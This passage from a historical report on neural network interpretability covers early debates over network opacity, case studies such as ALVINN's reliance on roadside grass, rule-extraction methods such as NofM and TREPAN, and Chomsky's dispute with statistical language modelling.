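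Minsky also saw that symbolic programs can be opaque. His example was a logical expression that a program has converted into a standard form to make it easier to process. In such a form, the condition "an odd number of these ten sensors are firing" can become a list of the 512 combinations that satisfy it. Each entry is clear, but the list doesn't state the general rule that the number must be odd. Minsky thought knowledge became unusable when its pieces were too small or too large to mean anything, and that hard problems need concepts in between.

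Minsky did not think opacity was always avoidable, or even always bad. In his theory, most parts of a human mind use other parts without any idea of how they work. At best, they build rough models of other parts by watching what those parts do, "like miniature scientists". Such a model can be useful even if it is wrong. This is an early description of what this report calls an after-the-fact explanation. Minsky was sceptical of such explanations even in people, because he thought self-examination rarely produced genuine insight.

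Stanley Friesen argued in the thread that the brain is itself a neural network and therefore proves that networks can do such things. Minsky called this "a dangerous rhetorical trick". His reason, as quoted by Nagle, was that people usually use "neural network" to mean one fairly uniform structure with one learning procedure, whereas the brain consists of at least 400 different architectures connected according to genetic instructions.

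In the essay, Minsky predicted that unless a network can "crystallize" its knowledge into clear sub-concepts, its learning will slow down and it will fail on problems beyond a certain complexity. He allowed that the limit might be high enough not to matter in practice. Large, fairly uniform networks have since succeeded without stalling, but this does not necessarily refute his prediction, because they may have succeeded by forming internal sub-concepts that nobody had labelled. Finding out requires examining their hidden units.

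### Hydrogen lines and a carbon monoxide line

Petrich replied to Minsky that people can sometimes read the weights. Chip makers etch circuits with plasma, a glowing gas whose light contains bright lines at wavelengths that depend on the substances present. Petrich and colleagues had trained a network to estimate from the spectrum of this light how much hydrogen was in the etching chamber. The largest weights fell in a few small regions of the spectrum. Most of these were hydrogen lines, but the group was surprised to find that one was a line of carbon monoxide, a product of the reaction. Petrich suggested that an improved version could use only these lines.

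This answers the complaint about reuse, at least in this case, because people extracted something from a trained network that they hadn't built into it, and could use it to design the next network.

It worked partly because each input was the brightness at one wavelength, and so had a physical meaning before training began. Physicists also already had tables, made independently of the network, of which substance shines at which wavelength. Finally, the useful information was in a few narrow bands of wavelengths, so the large weights stood out.

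Without these, the method is of little use. A single dot in a photograph of a giraffe has no meaning that a table could supply. Even when the inputs have names, the size of a weight is a poor guide to what an input does in a network with hidden units. In the alarm network, sensor A has a weight of 6 into both hidden units. This shows that A matters, but not that its firing turns the alarm on when B is silent and off when B is firing. In a network with dozens of layers, an input's effect depends on many such interactions. Petrich gave no figures for the etching network and claimed only to have managed this "occasionally".

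The carbon monoxide line should also have worried the network's owners a little, because the weights showed that the network depended on this gas but not whether that was safe. If the network was using the by-product to estimate hydrogen, its estimate might go wrong whenever something changed the amount of carbon monoxide but not the amount of hydrogen.

Petrich conceded other points, and agreed that it was very hard to imagine how to get a network to do what the General Problem Solver did. David Chalmers, then at Indiana University and later well known as a philosopher of consciousness, made no such concessions in *Re: Reasoning Paradigms* (1990). He accepted that a working model of something isn't an explanation of it, an objection that the psychologist Michael McCloskey raised against network models of the mind the following year. But he thought that having the model makes an explanation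 much easier to find. Brains are hard to study mainly because scientists can't get at them, whereas with a network they can record every unit, disable any part, and rerun it under different conditions. If he had the brain's program in a file on his workstation, he wrote, cognitive science would be transformed within five years.

Chalmers was right about the access, and every method of interpreting networks depends on it. Five years looks optimistic, since researchers have had complete access to large language models for longer than that and still do not fully understand them.

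### Names for hidden units

By the time of this argument, several researchers had already looked inside trained networks, with better evidence than Petrich's.

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton described a network that learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, which had the same shape and twelve members each. The network received a person and a relation, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, and nothing in the input indicated nationality or age. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, and it could then work out most of the remaining four.

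The inputs for the 24 people fed into a layer of only six hidden units, so the network had to describe each person with six numbers. Hinton looked at the weights and found that one unit separated the English from the Italians, another recorded a person's generation, and a third recorded the branch of the family. These are the kind of sub-concepts Minsky wanted, and no one had programmed them. They also explain how the network could answer questions that were not in its training data. A person's father is always one generation up in the same family, so knowing the person's generation and nationality greatly narrows the choice.

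Hinton's design made his network easier to interpret. The network represented 24 people with only six units, which left little spare capacity. Training also shrank every weight slightly at each step, so only useful weights stayed large. Family trees also have an obvious set of concepts to look for.

NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg published in 1987, was a harder case. It learned to read English aloud, taking seven letters at a time as input and producing the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and more than 18,000 weights. After training on about a thousand words transcribed from a child's speech, it got 95% of the sounds in those words right, and 78% in a further passage outside its training data.

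For a typical letter, about a fifth of the hidden units responded strongly, and most units helped represent several sounds, so naming the units one by one was not much use. Sejnowski and Rosenberg instead recorded the average response of each of the 80 hidden units to 79 letter-sound pairings, and had a computer group the pairings that produced similar responses. The vowels separated cleanly from the consonants, and similar sounds ended up close together. When they repeated this with networks that had started from different random weights, the final weights were completely different, but the groupings were nearly the same.

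So two networks can organise the task in the same way even when their individual numbers look unrelated. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know in general what a network has learned, but less useful for finding out why it mispronounced a particular word.

In 1988 Paul Gorman and Sejnowski applied a similar method to sonar. They trained a network to distinguish echoes from a metal cylinder on the seabed from those of a rock of similar shape. They had 208 echoes, each described by 60 numbers for the energy at different frequencies, and used half for training and half for testing. The network classified 73% of the test echoes correctly without hidden units and 90% with twelve. To see what the hidden units were doing, Gorman and Sejnowski multiplied each input by its weight, which shows how much that input contributed for a particular echo, and grouped the echoes by the results. They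 concluded that the units responded to how broad a range of frequencies an echo covered and to how it began and died away.

All these descriptions are plausible, and a person fitted each one to an already trained network. It is hard to tell from a description alone whether the network depends on the features described. A better test is to use the description to predict or prevent a failure.

### The grass beside the road

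Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network called ALVINN to steer a vehicle. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and it had 30 output units, one for each steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. The version with four hidden units had 3,994 weights, according to Waibel's lecture *ALVINN*. Pomerleau trained the network on about four minutes of a person's driving. It could then keep the vehicle on country lanes or motorways at up to 55 miles per hour.

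*Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 Scientific American article, reports that the vehicle suddenly swerved as it came to a bridge in 1991, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He had to test how the network responded to many different images before he found the cause, which was that it had been steering by the grass.

*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau's 1992 doctoral thesis on this work, shows the same cause in the weights. The network was trained on less than two miles of highway with grass all along the left side. In the camera image the grass was a dark triangle in the top left corner. The triangle grew as the vehicle drifted left, so its size was a good guide to how far to turn right. In Pomerleau's diagrams the weights from the top corners were large, while those from the centre and bottom, where the road was, were mostly small. On a bridge, a concrete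 barrier replaced the grass. In images with a guardrail in that corner, the network's average steering error more than doubled.

A longer training drive might not have helped. Grass is a reliable guide along most of the road, so a network that uses it makes smaller errors almost everywhere and large ones on the occasional bridge. Its total error can still be lower than that of a network that ignores grass. Training had reduced the total error as intended, but the resulting network would have crashed.

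Pomerleau first tried adding random speckle to the training images, a standard way to stop networks relying on accidents of the data. This made the steering worse, because speckle hides thin lane markings but not a large patch of grass, so the network relied on the grass even more. He then had the program add a solid shape or recolour an existing one in three of every four image presentations, usually near the top corners, so that whatever appeared there was no longer a dependable guide. The new network had small weights in the corners and steered mainly by the line at the left of its lane. It handled the guardrail images about as well as the rest.

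On the road, the old network had driven about four miles before failing at the bridge. The new one crossed the same bridge, and its best run was 21.2 miles, which Pomerleau reports as a world record for autonomous driving. That run ended when the road changed width. These are single runs in different traffic, so the ratio between the distances means little. But when Pomerleau removed the cause given in the explanation, the failure went away, which is better evidence than any of the earlier studies had.

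He also admitted that the weight diagrams showed little, even with four hidden units. One unit looked like a detector for a road on the left but also responded weakly to a road on the right. Another had large weights along one edge of the image, which he called puzzling. In one network, two of the four units seemed to do harm because they nearly always suppressed the correct steering direction.

Pomerleau presented the network with roads at every position and angle, and measured how much each hidden unit contributed to each output. Two units that had looked harmful turned out to be suppressing the wrong directions. He had trained one network on a road without left turns, and its weight diagram looked normal, but the same measurements showed that it would steer wrongly whenever the road turned left. The method requires a feature that matters to the task and that the experimenter can vary smoothly,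 such as the position of a road. Pomerleau expected speech and handwriting to be harder to analyze this way.

His complete system combined neural networks with symbolic rules, the kind of mixture Minsky recommended. Separate networks handled different types of road, and the rules helped decide which network should drive and which way to turn at a junction.

### Rules as approximations

Pomerleau and Petrich tried to show that networks were less opaque than their critics thought. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) that networks don't contain the rules critics hoped to find, even when such rules seem to describe their behaviour. A network's weights act as soft constraints, each of which pushes the result in one direction but can be outweighed by the others. Together they often produce a result that looks as if the network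 had followed a rule.

In English, for example, *c* before *e* usually sounds like *s*, as in "cent". A network like NETtalk may nearly always follow this pattern, but it doesn't look up a rule. Many of its weights favour an *s* sound when an *e* follows, and in "cello" the influence of the other letters might outweigh them. A program that printed the rule to explain how the network pronounced "cent" would give a plausible explanation but not a faithful one, because the network didn't use the rule.

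On this view, people who expect a trace like MYCIN's from a network misunderstand what sort of thing it is. An explanation of a network should instead resemble those in physics, where a simple law can describe the overall behaviour of many small interactions.

Smolensky's argument is less reassuring to anyone who has to rely on a network. An approximate description will be wrong in some cases, and those may be the cases that matter, as the bridge was for ALVINN. The accuracy of the approximation has to be measured for each network, which researchers were starting to make possible by extracting rules from trained networks.

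Smolensky also conceded that networks were "quite difficult to analyze" for the high-level properties that a theory of human abilities needs. He explained that people write knowledge down as rules so that anyone can get at it, different people can check whether a conclusion follows, and beginners can apply it without much experience of the subject. Sciences and legal systems need all of this. But he claimed that an individual mind mostly works in another way, so the case for networks as models of thought doesn't carry over to a court or a hospital.

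### Fodor and Pylyshyn's different charge

The most famous attack on connectionism in these years was *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. They argued that a network had the wrong structure to be a mind. Their criticism is easy to confuse with Minsky's because he also thought that networks lacked something symbolic systems had, but Fodor and Pylyshyn weren't complaining that nobody could read a network.

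Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument was that networks don't explain what they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat, for example, can also think that the cat chased the dog. If thoughts are built from parts, as sentences are, we should expect this, because both thoughts use the same parts and the same way of combining them. But a network can have a unit for the first thought and none for the second. Someone could wire it to have both, or training might produce both, though nothing about networks as such requires it. So even a network that matched human behaviour would not explain why human minds are always systematic.

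The symbolic researchers still left networks a role. A brain made of simple connected units might carry out symbolic operations, much as a computer's circuits do. Connectionism would then be a theory of the machinery and would add nothing new about thinking. Smolensky disagreed because he thought the rules were only approximately true and that an exact account had to describe the network.

One of Fodor and Pylyshyn's own examples shows most clearly how their objection differs from Minsky's charge. It is a network that models how people see the Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that seems to flip between two orientations. Its designers labeled each unit with one feature of the cube in one orientation. Features that belong together support each other, and rival features suppress each other, so the network settles into one view or the other. Anyone can read this network, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's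 objection still applies because the labels are for the reader's benefit and the units don't combine as words do in a sentence.

A system can also have structure without being understandable. If every name in MYCIN's rules were replaced with a random string, the program would give the same advice and keep its structure, but no doctor could follow it. A trained network that handled every rearrangement of every sentence would partly answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection, even if no one could interpret its weights. ALVINN had no structured representations, but Pomerleau understood it well enough to get it across the bridge.

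## Turning networks into rules, 1988 to 2000

Pomerleau found ALVINN's fault by studying one small network by hand. Other researchers wanted a program that could take any trained network and print what it had learned as if-then rules like MYCIN's. They called this rule extraction. If it worked, people could keep a network's accuracy and also have rules they could read, check and reuse. That would answer most of Minsky's complaint about opaque coefficients.

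### If-then reasons from a table of weights

Stephen Gallant of Northeastern University in Boston wanted to build expert systems without having to get rules out of human specialists, which was the slowest and most expensive part of the work. A network could learn from examples instead. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) described a program called MACIE that ran a consultation using only a table of learned weights. The United States granted a patent for the invention, *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, in March 1988.

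The demonstration used an imaginary factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. A fuel cell turns the gases into water for the drink and electricity for the squeezer and the refrigerator. Eight unreliable gauges monitor the process (one hydrogen gauge is wrong 15% of the time and the other 25%), and the system has to work out which of eight faults has occurred, if any. Gallant listed how each fault affects the gauges, flipped readings at random to imitate the errors, and trained a network on 10,000 examples in about a minute. On a test that gave extra weight to hydrogen faults, the network scored about 81%, against 51% for always answering "no fault". It would diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges looked normal, provided the other gauges showed the right pattern, a case that someone writing rules by hand could easily have missed.

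A smaller example of Gallant's shows how the program reasons. There are three possible conclusions and three facts:

| Conclusion | Constant | Weight of V1 | Weight of V2 | Weight of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

A fact counts as +1 if true, −1 if false and 0 if unknown, and the conclusion with the highest total wins. Suppose the user has said only that V2 is true. The totals for G1, G2 and G3 are then 1, −3 and 4. G3 leads G2 by 7, and the two unknown facts could narrow that lead by at most 2, because their weights for G2 and G3 are similar. The program therefore rules out G2. V3 could still put G1 ahead, so the program asks the user about it. G1 wins if V3 is true and G3 wins if it is false, whatever the value of V1.

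MACIE uses the same arithmetic to give reasons for its conclusions. When V3 is true, G1 is so far ahead that no values of V1 and V2 can change the result, so "if V3, then G1" is a correct rule about this table. Nobody wrote that rule, and Gallant found it amusing that MACIE justified its conclusions with if-then rules when "there are no such rules in the knowledge base".

MYCIN printed the rule it had just run, whereas a rule extracted this way describes what the network's weights guarantee. It is still trustworthy because it can't contradict the network, but it explains only one conclusion at a time. The lemonade network was also an easy case, since it had no hidden units and every weight linked a named gauge to a named fault.

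### Searching for every combination that turns a unit on

To describe a whole network, a program also needs rules for the hidden units. The obvious method, which researchers call SUBSET, treats each unit as either on or off. For each unit, it looks for sets of inputs that guarantee a total above the threshold, whatever the values of the other inputs, and turns each set it finds into a rule.

SUBSET works well on the alarm network. Its rules amount to "at least one, and not both," which a person can also find by checking the four cases.

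The trouble is that the number of sets doubles with each added input. A unit with *n* inputs has 2^*n* sets, which is 4 for two inputs, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. A standard test for rule extraction used stretches of DNA 57 letters long. The network has one input for each of the four possible letters at each position, or 228 in all, so a hidden unit connected to all of them has about 4 × 10^68 sets.

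Shortcuts can reduce the search, but the results are still hard to read. If a unit comes on whenever any five of its ten inputs are on, SUBSET has to list 252 rules, and no single rule shows that the unit is just checking whether at least five inputs are on. Minsky saw the same problem in logical expressions converted to a standard form.

### Two of A, C and F

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin noticed that SUBSET's long lists often hid counting rules of this sort. Their *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* presented a method called NofM that looks for these rules directly, in the form "if at least N of these M conditions are true". This form includes "and" rules, where N = M, and "or" rules, where N = 1.

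Their example is a unit Z with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Inputs A, C and F have weights between 6.0 and 6.2, and B, D, E and G have weights between 1.0 and 1.2. The method has six steps:

1. Group the links with similar weights. This gives a group of three and a group of four.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which is 6.1 for the large links and 1.1 for the small ones.
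3. Remove any group that never affects the result. One large link and all four small ones reach only 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is below the threshold. Two large links reach 12.2 by themselves. The small links never make a difference, so they go.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, to make up for what the earlier steps changed.
5. Write out what is left as a rule: Z is true if 6.1 × (how many of A, C and F are true) is more than 10.9.
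6. Get rid of the numbers if possible. One true input gives 6.1 and two give 12.2, so the rule is "if 2 of {A, C, F}, then Z".

SUBSET would search 128 sets to reach the same result, and would state it as three rules.

The method makes two approximations that can cause trouble. One is in step 3, where the sums are rarely so simple in practice. The program usually goes through the training examples and removes any group that isn't needed to answer any of them correctly. If a group matters only in situations missing from the training data, the extracted rule will leave it out. A rule set made this way for ALVINN could have omitted whatever the network did at bridges.

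The other approximation is to treat units as on or off when they are sigmoids. With one large link and all the small ones on, Z's total is 0.4 below the threshold, so it outputs 0.40, not 0. With just two large links on, it outputs 0.79. The rule treats these outputs as false and true, but the next layer receives the actual numbers. The rounding does little harm if the totals usually fall far from the threshold, and Towell and Shavlik found that the units in their trained networks were nearly always close to 0 or 1.

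### What the DNA networks had learned

Towell and Shavlik built their networks from rules, which was unusual. Their program, KBANN, took rules from biologists and made a unit for each named condition. It gave large weights to the links that a rule used, and added other links with small weights so that training could revise the rules. Before training, the network gave the same answers as the rules.

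They tried this on two problems. One was to recognise promoters, the places on DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. The other was to recognise splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The biologists' rules classified only 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly.

Training greatly improved on this. The promoter network had about 3,000 links, and the rules NofM extracted from it were about as accurate on new DNA as the network. The same was true for splice junctions. SUBSET's rules were significantly less accurate than the networks on both problems. On promoters, NofM's rules were also more accurate than those of EITHER, a program that revises the biologists' rules without using a network. Networks were therefore useful for improving rules, even for someone who only wanted the rules.

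The extracted rules also contained some biological information. The original rules required an exact match to sequences such as CTTGAC at particular positions, but the extracted rules accepted partial matches and weighted some letters more than others. They also dropped a whole set of conditions on what the biologists called conformation. EITHER dropped them too, which suggests that the data, rather than the extraction method, was the reason.

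Towell and Shavlik admitted that their rules were "somewhat murky". One rule adds 5.0 for every letter that matches a certain pattern, 3.1 for every match with another, and so on through seven patterns. Matches with three of the seven subtract from the total. The rule then checks whether the total is more than 10. It is much shorter than a list of 3,000 links, but it is still a unit with weights and a threshold.

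Jay Alexander and Michael Mozer of the University of Colorado questioned whether such formulas were completely symbolic. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, they looked for the simple rule nearest to each unit. A perfect "2 of {A, C, F}" unit would have equal weights on A, C and F, zero weights on its other four inputs, and a threshold of 1.5 times the shared weight. They called such a pattern a template. Their program scaled each template to fit the unit's actual weights as closely as possible, then chose the one that fit best.

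For a unit with *k* inputs there are 2*k* · 3^(*k*−1) possible counting rules, if conditions can also be negative. With 20 inputs, that is over 46 billion. But for any given number of conditions, the best-fitting rule uses the inputs with the largest weights, so the program can skip nearly all the other rules. If the 20 inputs are coded as −1 and +1, it has to check only 110 rules.

For promoters, this produced a single rule that classifies a stretch of DNA as a promoter if at least 5 of 13 particular letters are in place. This simpler model was right on 87.6% of new examples, about seven points below the network's 94.2%. On two other tasks, the rules were about as accurate as the network. Rules for telling Democrats from Republicans by their votes in Congress scored 95.9% against the network's 95.7%, and rules for diagnosing breast tumours scored 95.2% against 95.8%.

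Alexander and Mozer also used an artificial puzzle in which the answer is yes when exactly two of six statements are true. The network had two hidden units, and the extracted rules showed that one detected "at least two" and the other "at least three". The output came on when the first condition was met but the second was not, just as the alarm network detects "at least one, and not both". These rules gave the right answer for all 432 possible inputs.

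Towell and Shavlik themselves stated that NofM worked only on networks built from rules, a more basic limit than unclear rules. The method therefore suited people who already knew roughly what the network should do. In a network built from rules, a hidden unit started out meaning, say, "the letters around position −35 are right", and training changed that meaning only a little, so the extracted rules could use the original names. In an ordinary network, a rule might read "if 2 of {unit 3, unit 9, unit 17}", and each of those units would be a mixture that nobody had named.

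### Proving a rule with intervals

Sebastian Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, avoided naming hidden units. His *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* introduced validity interval analysis, which tests whether a proposed rule about a network's inputs and outputs is always true. The method tracks the range of values each unit could take and narrows those ranges until it finds a contradiction or can narrow them no further.

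Suppose, for example, that the alarm network's sensors report smoke levels anywhere from 0 to 1 and its hidden units are sigmoids. Someone proposes the rule "if A reads at least 0.6 and B reads at most 0.3, the alarm sounds", where "sounds" means an output above 0.5. Infinitely many readings meet the rule's conditions, so it is impossible to test them all.

In the forward pass, 6*a* + 6*b* must lie between 3.6 and 7.8, which puts h1 between 0.65 and 0.99, and h2 between almost 0 and 0.23. In the worst case, with h1 at 0.65 and h2 at 0.23, the total at the output unit would be about −0.9 and the alarm would stay silent. The pass therefore doesn't prove that the alarm will sound, although this worst case may never occur.

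Working backwards from the output proves the rule. If the rule were false, some reading it covers would give an output total of zero or less. Since h2 is at most 0.23, h1 would then have to be at most 0.76, so 6*a* + 6*b* would be at most about 4.2. Since h1 is at least 0.65, h2 would also have to be at least 0.13, so 6*a* + 6*b* would be at least about 7.1. No reading can meet both requirements, so the rule is true for every reading it covers.

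Thrun's method can prove that a network follows a rule, which a good score on test examples can't do, and it works however the computation is spread across the hidden units. But someone or something has to propose the rule first. According to Craven and Shavlik, whose own method appeared soon afterwards, Thrun had no way to search for a short set of rules that covered the whole network. In large networks, the ranges can also become so loose that the method fails to prove true rules.

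### Growing a tree from the network's answers

Mark Craven, Shavlik's doctoral student, took the opposite approach and ignored the weights. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, described TREPAN, a program that runs a network on many inputs and builds a decision tree that imitates its answers. It works on any opaque classifier, not just neural networks.

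Ordinary programs for learning decision trees choose each question by checking how well it separates the training examples, and they soon run short of examples. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets had 303 heart patients. After four yes-or-no questions, a branch contains about 19 of them on average, which is too few to choose the next question reliably. TREPAN can generate any number of additional patients by drawing random values that fit the answers so far and using the network to classify the results. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 real or generated cases before choosing each question.

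TREPAN first expands the branch where the tree stands to gain most, which it measures by

(share of cases that reach the branch) × (1 − fidelity in that branch)

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the tree gives the same answer as the network. Suppose 40% of cases reach one branch, where the tree matches the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it matches 70% of the time. Mismatches in the first branch make up 2% of all cases and those in the second make up 3%, so TREPAN extends the second branch first. The tree's questions can count conditions, as NofM's rules do, such as "are at least two of these three true?" TREPAN stops extending a branch when the network almost certainly gives the same answer to every case in it, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a set size, which was 15 questions in these experiments.

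Craven and Shavlik tested the trees on data not used in training. They compared the results with those of C4.5, a well-known program by Ross Quinlan that learns trees directly from the training data.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
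| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

In every task, TREPAN's tree was less accurate than the network but more accurate than C4.5's. The difference from C4.5 was most striking in the heart task, where both programs started with the same patients but copying a network gave a tree about 11 points better. TREPAN's trees were also small. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5's tree had 155 questions and TREPAN's had 10, although TREPAN's questions were more complicated and contained 36 conditions in total.

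The invented cases are a weak point. TREPAN picks each value separately, according to how common it is in the training data, so it can produce a patient whose combination of features no real patient has. The network still classifies such a patient, and the tree may use up some of its questions imitating answers that will never matter. This could lower its fidelity on real patients, which is the measure reported in the table.

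Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), extended the tests to groups of networks working together and to a network that controlled lifts. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* reports that the tree was as accurate as a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark.

Craven and Shavlik counted questions and conditions because comprehensibility is hard to measure directly, so these results don't show that people understood the trees. Michie's ultra-strong criterion would have required them to give the trees to doctors and see whether the doctors got better at diagnosis.

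### Accuracy, fidelity and the case for throwing the network away

By the middle of the 1990s there were enough methods to need sorting. Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle provided the standard scheme in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). As the lecture notes *Understanding the data* summarise it, methods differ in these respects:

- **Expressive power** is the kind of rule a method can produce, such as plain if-then rules or counting rules.
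- **Translucency** is how far a method looks inside the network. SUBSET and NofM analyse each unit, while TREPAN uses only the network's inputs and outputs.
- **Quality** covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if retraining the network leads to rules that give the same answers.

The promoter results show the difference between accuracy and fidelity, which people often confuse. TREPAN's tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of the test sequences. Each sequence had only two possible answers, so whenever the two models disagreed, one of them was right. Since the network was three points more accurate overall, it must have been right in about 60% of the disagreements and the tree in the other 40%. The tree classified the DNA sequences nearly as accurately as the network, but it failed as an explanation of the network on one sequence in seven, where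 it gave a different answer.

High fidelity can also be misleading. If sensor B never fires in a maintenance log, the rule "if A fires, sound the alarm" has 100% fidelity to the correct alarm network on that log, but it mispredicts the network whenever B fires. Even when a rule and a network always agree, the network may reach its answers differently, as Smolensky argued.

Rule extraction faces a dilemma because rules that match the network in every case make it unnecessary, while any others are wrong about it somewhere. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, ask why anyone would use deep learning if a simpler model can capture its decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin includes the dilemma in a wider argument for models that need no separate explanation.

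A supporter of rule extraction can accept the first half. The heart patients' tree was much better because Craven and Shavlik had trained a network first, and a hospital satisfied with 81.8% accuracy could use the tree and delete the network. The network would then have been a tool for finding good rules, and its opacity would hardly matter because no patient would depend on it.

The second half is more serious for anyone who keeps using the network and relies on the rules to explain it. A biologist looking for ideas about promoters can tolerate a description that is wrong one time in seven, because experiments will test the ideas anyway. But someone who wants to know why the network gave a particular answer needs the description to be right in that case. Running the tree alongside the network reveals the cases where their answers differ, but not those where they produce the same answer in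 different ways.

### From rules to automata and distillation

Tickle, Andrews and colleagues observed in *Truth will come to light* (1998) that most of the early methods applied to networks in which signals pass straight from input to output. Recurrent networks instead process a sequence one item at a time and feed the state of their hidden units back in at each step, so their response to an item depends on the items before it.

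A natural description of such a network is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Baron's early survey, *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, describes methods for extracting automata from networks that had learned to recognise formal languages. Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd. A researcher records the hidden units after every symbol and finds that their values fall into two clusters. Reading a 1 always moves the network to the other cluster, and reading a 0 leaves it where it is. The automaton therefore has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and describes what the network does with strings of any length.

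That description holds only while the clusters stay separate. Hidden units take continuous values, so small errors can build up over a long string until the network drifts from one cluster into another. The automaton doesn't drift, so it would then fail the test of fidelity to the network, even though it still described the task correctly.

Rule extraction faded as networks grew. Browne and Swift found that researchers who work on deep networks, which have many layers, rarely mention it, although they use similar methods under the name of knowledge distillation. Distillation trains a simpler model to imitate a larger one, as TREPAN did. Geoffrey Hinton and Nicholas Frosst distilled a network into a decision tree in 2017. But people usually use distillation to reduce the computation a model needs, and the simpler model is usually another neural network, which is no easier to understand.

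Size was only part of the reason. The extracted rules for promoters, votes and heart disease were readable because, as in Petrich's etching network, the inputs already had names. A tree that imitated an image classifier with perfect fidelity could still explain nothing, because each branch would test something like whether the 412th pixel was darker than a certain shade of grey.

Browne and Swift support this point with a calculation that finds the smallest change to an input that would alter a network's output. For a loan application, the result might be that the bank would have lent the money if the applicant had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. Most people would accept that as an explanation. For a photograph, the same calculation usually finds faint changes to many dots that a person can't see, and researchers regard the result as a puzzling error. Restricting the change to one dot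 makes it visible but no more meaningful. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but income means something to people and a single dot doesn't. To get useful rules out of an image network, researchers would first have to find quantities in its hidden layers that correspond to things people can name.

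## Whether a model that fits the data explains anything, 1991 to 2011 and after

Researchers developed rule extraction for people who used networks for practical tasks, such as diagnosing patients or finding genes. If the rules turned out badly, the network could still do its task. But a psychologist who trains a network to find out how people read wants an explanation, not just the correct pronunciation of "yacht", which people can already supply. A network that gives the right answers for reasons nobody can work out may not provide one.

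Linguists had already had this argument about much simpler statistical models.

### Chomsky's objection and Jelinek's speech recogniser

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that probabilistic models offer "no particular insight" into some fundamental questions about sentence structure. He was thinking of Markov chains, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words, as Shannon's model did. Norvig's essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* sets out the main argument. English speakers say "I never fiddle around with electrical equipment" but "She never fiddles around with electrical equipment", and they can repeat "ever" any number of times after "never". A chain that predicts each word from the previous ten can't determine whether "fiddle" or "fiddles" is correct when a dozen copies of "ever" separate the verb from its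 subject.

Norvig accepts this argument but notes that it rules out only Markov chains. A probabilistic model can get the verb right if it records whether the subject was "I" or "she", however many words separate the subject from the verb.

In 1969 Chomsky went further and called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion. As Norvig reconstructs the reasoning, a sentence that nobody has used before would get a probability of zero, yet people produce new sentences all the time. But modellers can avoid zeros by smoothing, which reserves some probability for sequences that haven't appeared in the data. The simplest method adds one to every count. If "green" occurs 40,000 times in a text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a word that never follows it gets a probability of 1 in 50,000 of coming next, instead of zero.

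Fred Jelinek, who did much to make such models useful, had nearly become a linguist himself. In 1961, while finishing a doctorate in information theory, he sat in on Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch fields, but his adviser made him complete the degree first. He then took a job at Cornell because the linguist Charles Hockett hoped to work with him on applying information theory to language. By the time Jelinek asked when they would start, Hockett had lost interest and was composing operas. Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* (2011) quotes the speech in which Jelinek told this story.

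From 1972 Jelinek led IBM's research on speech recognition. Given a recorded sound *A*, his group's programs looked for the sequence of words *W* that gave the largest value of

*P*(*W*) × *P*(*A* | *W*)

The first factor is the probability that anyone would say those words, and the second is the probability that someone saying them would make that sound. "Their" and "there" sound the same, so the second factor is the same for both. But "their" is far more common after "they lost", which makes the first factor larger, so the program writes "their".

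The group estimated *P*(*W*) largely from counts of three-word sequences, the kind of model Chomsky had dismissed. By the mid-1980s its Tangora system could take dictation with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, although the speaker had to pause between words. Jelinek became known for joking that the recogniser improved whenever a linguist left the group. Norvig quotes a remark by Steve Abney that, by 1996, anyone at the computational linguists' annual banquet who couldn't talk about statistical methods risked being mistaken for kitchen help.

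None of this contradicted Chomsky's point about insight. People don't decide what to say by looking up three-word sequences, but a model that works this way can still transcribe speech.

### Networks that read aloud

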